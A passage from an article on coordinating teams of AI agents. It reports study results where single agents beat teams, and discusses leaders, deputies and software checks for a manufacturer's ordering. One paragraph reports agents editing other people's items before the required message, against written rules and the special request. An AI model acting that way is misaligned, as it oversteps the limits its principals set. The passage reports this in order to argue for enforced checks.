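- Colleagues or friends share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a special request.

The single agent did better in all four. These are the results for the two Claude models when the agents in a team could send one another messages:

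| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and the displaced one rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group order, special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

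These agents served different people with competing wishes, while the manufacturer's agents serve one principal who wants one order, so the manufacturer should not expect gaps this large. Some of the same behaviour could still occur. In the computing setting, 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents did something in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause, but the drop is consistent with agents leaving work to one another.

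Paliskara and colleagues then tried adding a leader, with mixed results. In the computing setting, every version helped, whether only the leader could change jobs or the leader just gave advice. The gains ranged from 13 to 57 percentage points, measured as a share of the best possible value. A leader told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. This comparison slightly favours the leader, because the single agent wasn't told to put value ahead of equal shares.

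In the hardest software release, adding a leader without guidance lowered Opus 5's result from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5's from 55% to 44%. When the leader and the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the leader dropped the last fix at the start, the results rose to 95% and 96%. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order did just as well without a leader, at 97%. The results with a priority order come from about five runs each, so small differences mean little. They suggest that the group mainly lacked a decision about what mattered most, and that a leader helps if someone has given it that decision.

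Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders in which a team had failed. Letting only a leader place the order made no real difference. Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of reruns with this rule and 46% without it, and Sonnet 5 in 29% and 30%. Teams usually failed because the agent placed the order before reading its messages. When software blocked the order until the agent had read them, the figures rose to 73% for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. The manufacturer could likewise block an order for P while the purchasing agent has unread reports about it, since an owner that ignores its watchers' reports knows no more than an agent working alone.

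Written rules alone were not very reliable. Some teams had a rule that no agent should change another person's items before getting a message from that person's agent. Requests succeeded more often with such rules in the prompt, but more than 90% of the edits that changed another person's items against the special request still came before any such message. A principal who wants only the purchasing agent and its deputy to order P should therefore remove the ordering tool from the assistant, and have software check the claim before it sends an order for the purchasing agent or the deputy.

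### A bottleneck and a single point of failure

Vitillo warns in a blog post about leader election that a leader can become a bottleneck and is a single point of failure, so he recommends looking for other solutions first. If the supplier accepts idempotency keys, for example, the manufacturer may not need an owner to prevent duplicate orders, although it may still want one to prevent conflicting responses.

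The severity of the bottleneck depends on how many occurrences arrive together. If the purchasing agent needs 45 seconds for each shortage and 40 parts run low at once, the last order goes out after half an hour. That delay is acceptable for spare parts but not for alarms. Vitillo suggests dividing the work and giving each portion its own leader, which adds complexity. The purchasing agent could own half the parts and the warehouse agent the other half, which would cut the wait to 15 minutes.

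But some rules apply to all the parts at once. If €1,000 remains in the monthly budget, both owners may see it and each spend €800, just as the two doctors both went off call. The database has to check such a rule when it records each order, or one agent has to approve spending for both halves.

*Options for orchestrating periodic tasks* presents the usual choice for dealing with the single point of failure, which is to accept the risk of running one copy or hold an election. Elastic chose an election, in which the remaining computers pick a new leader when the current one stops responding. For a small group of agents, a named deputy serves the same purpose, but it protects only against failures that don't also affect the deputy. If both agents use the same model from the same provider, one outage stops them both, and they may misread the ledger in the same way. The deputy should preferably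 run on a different provider's model, with a person as a further backup who gets the list of unanswered shortages.
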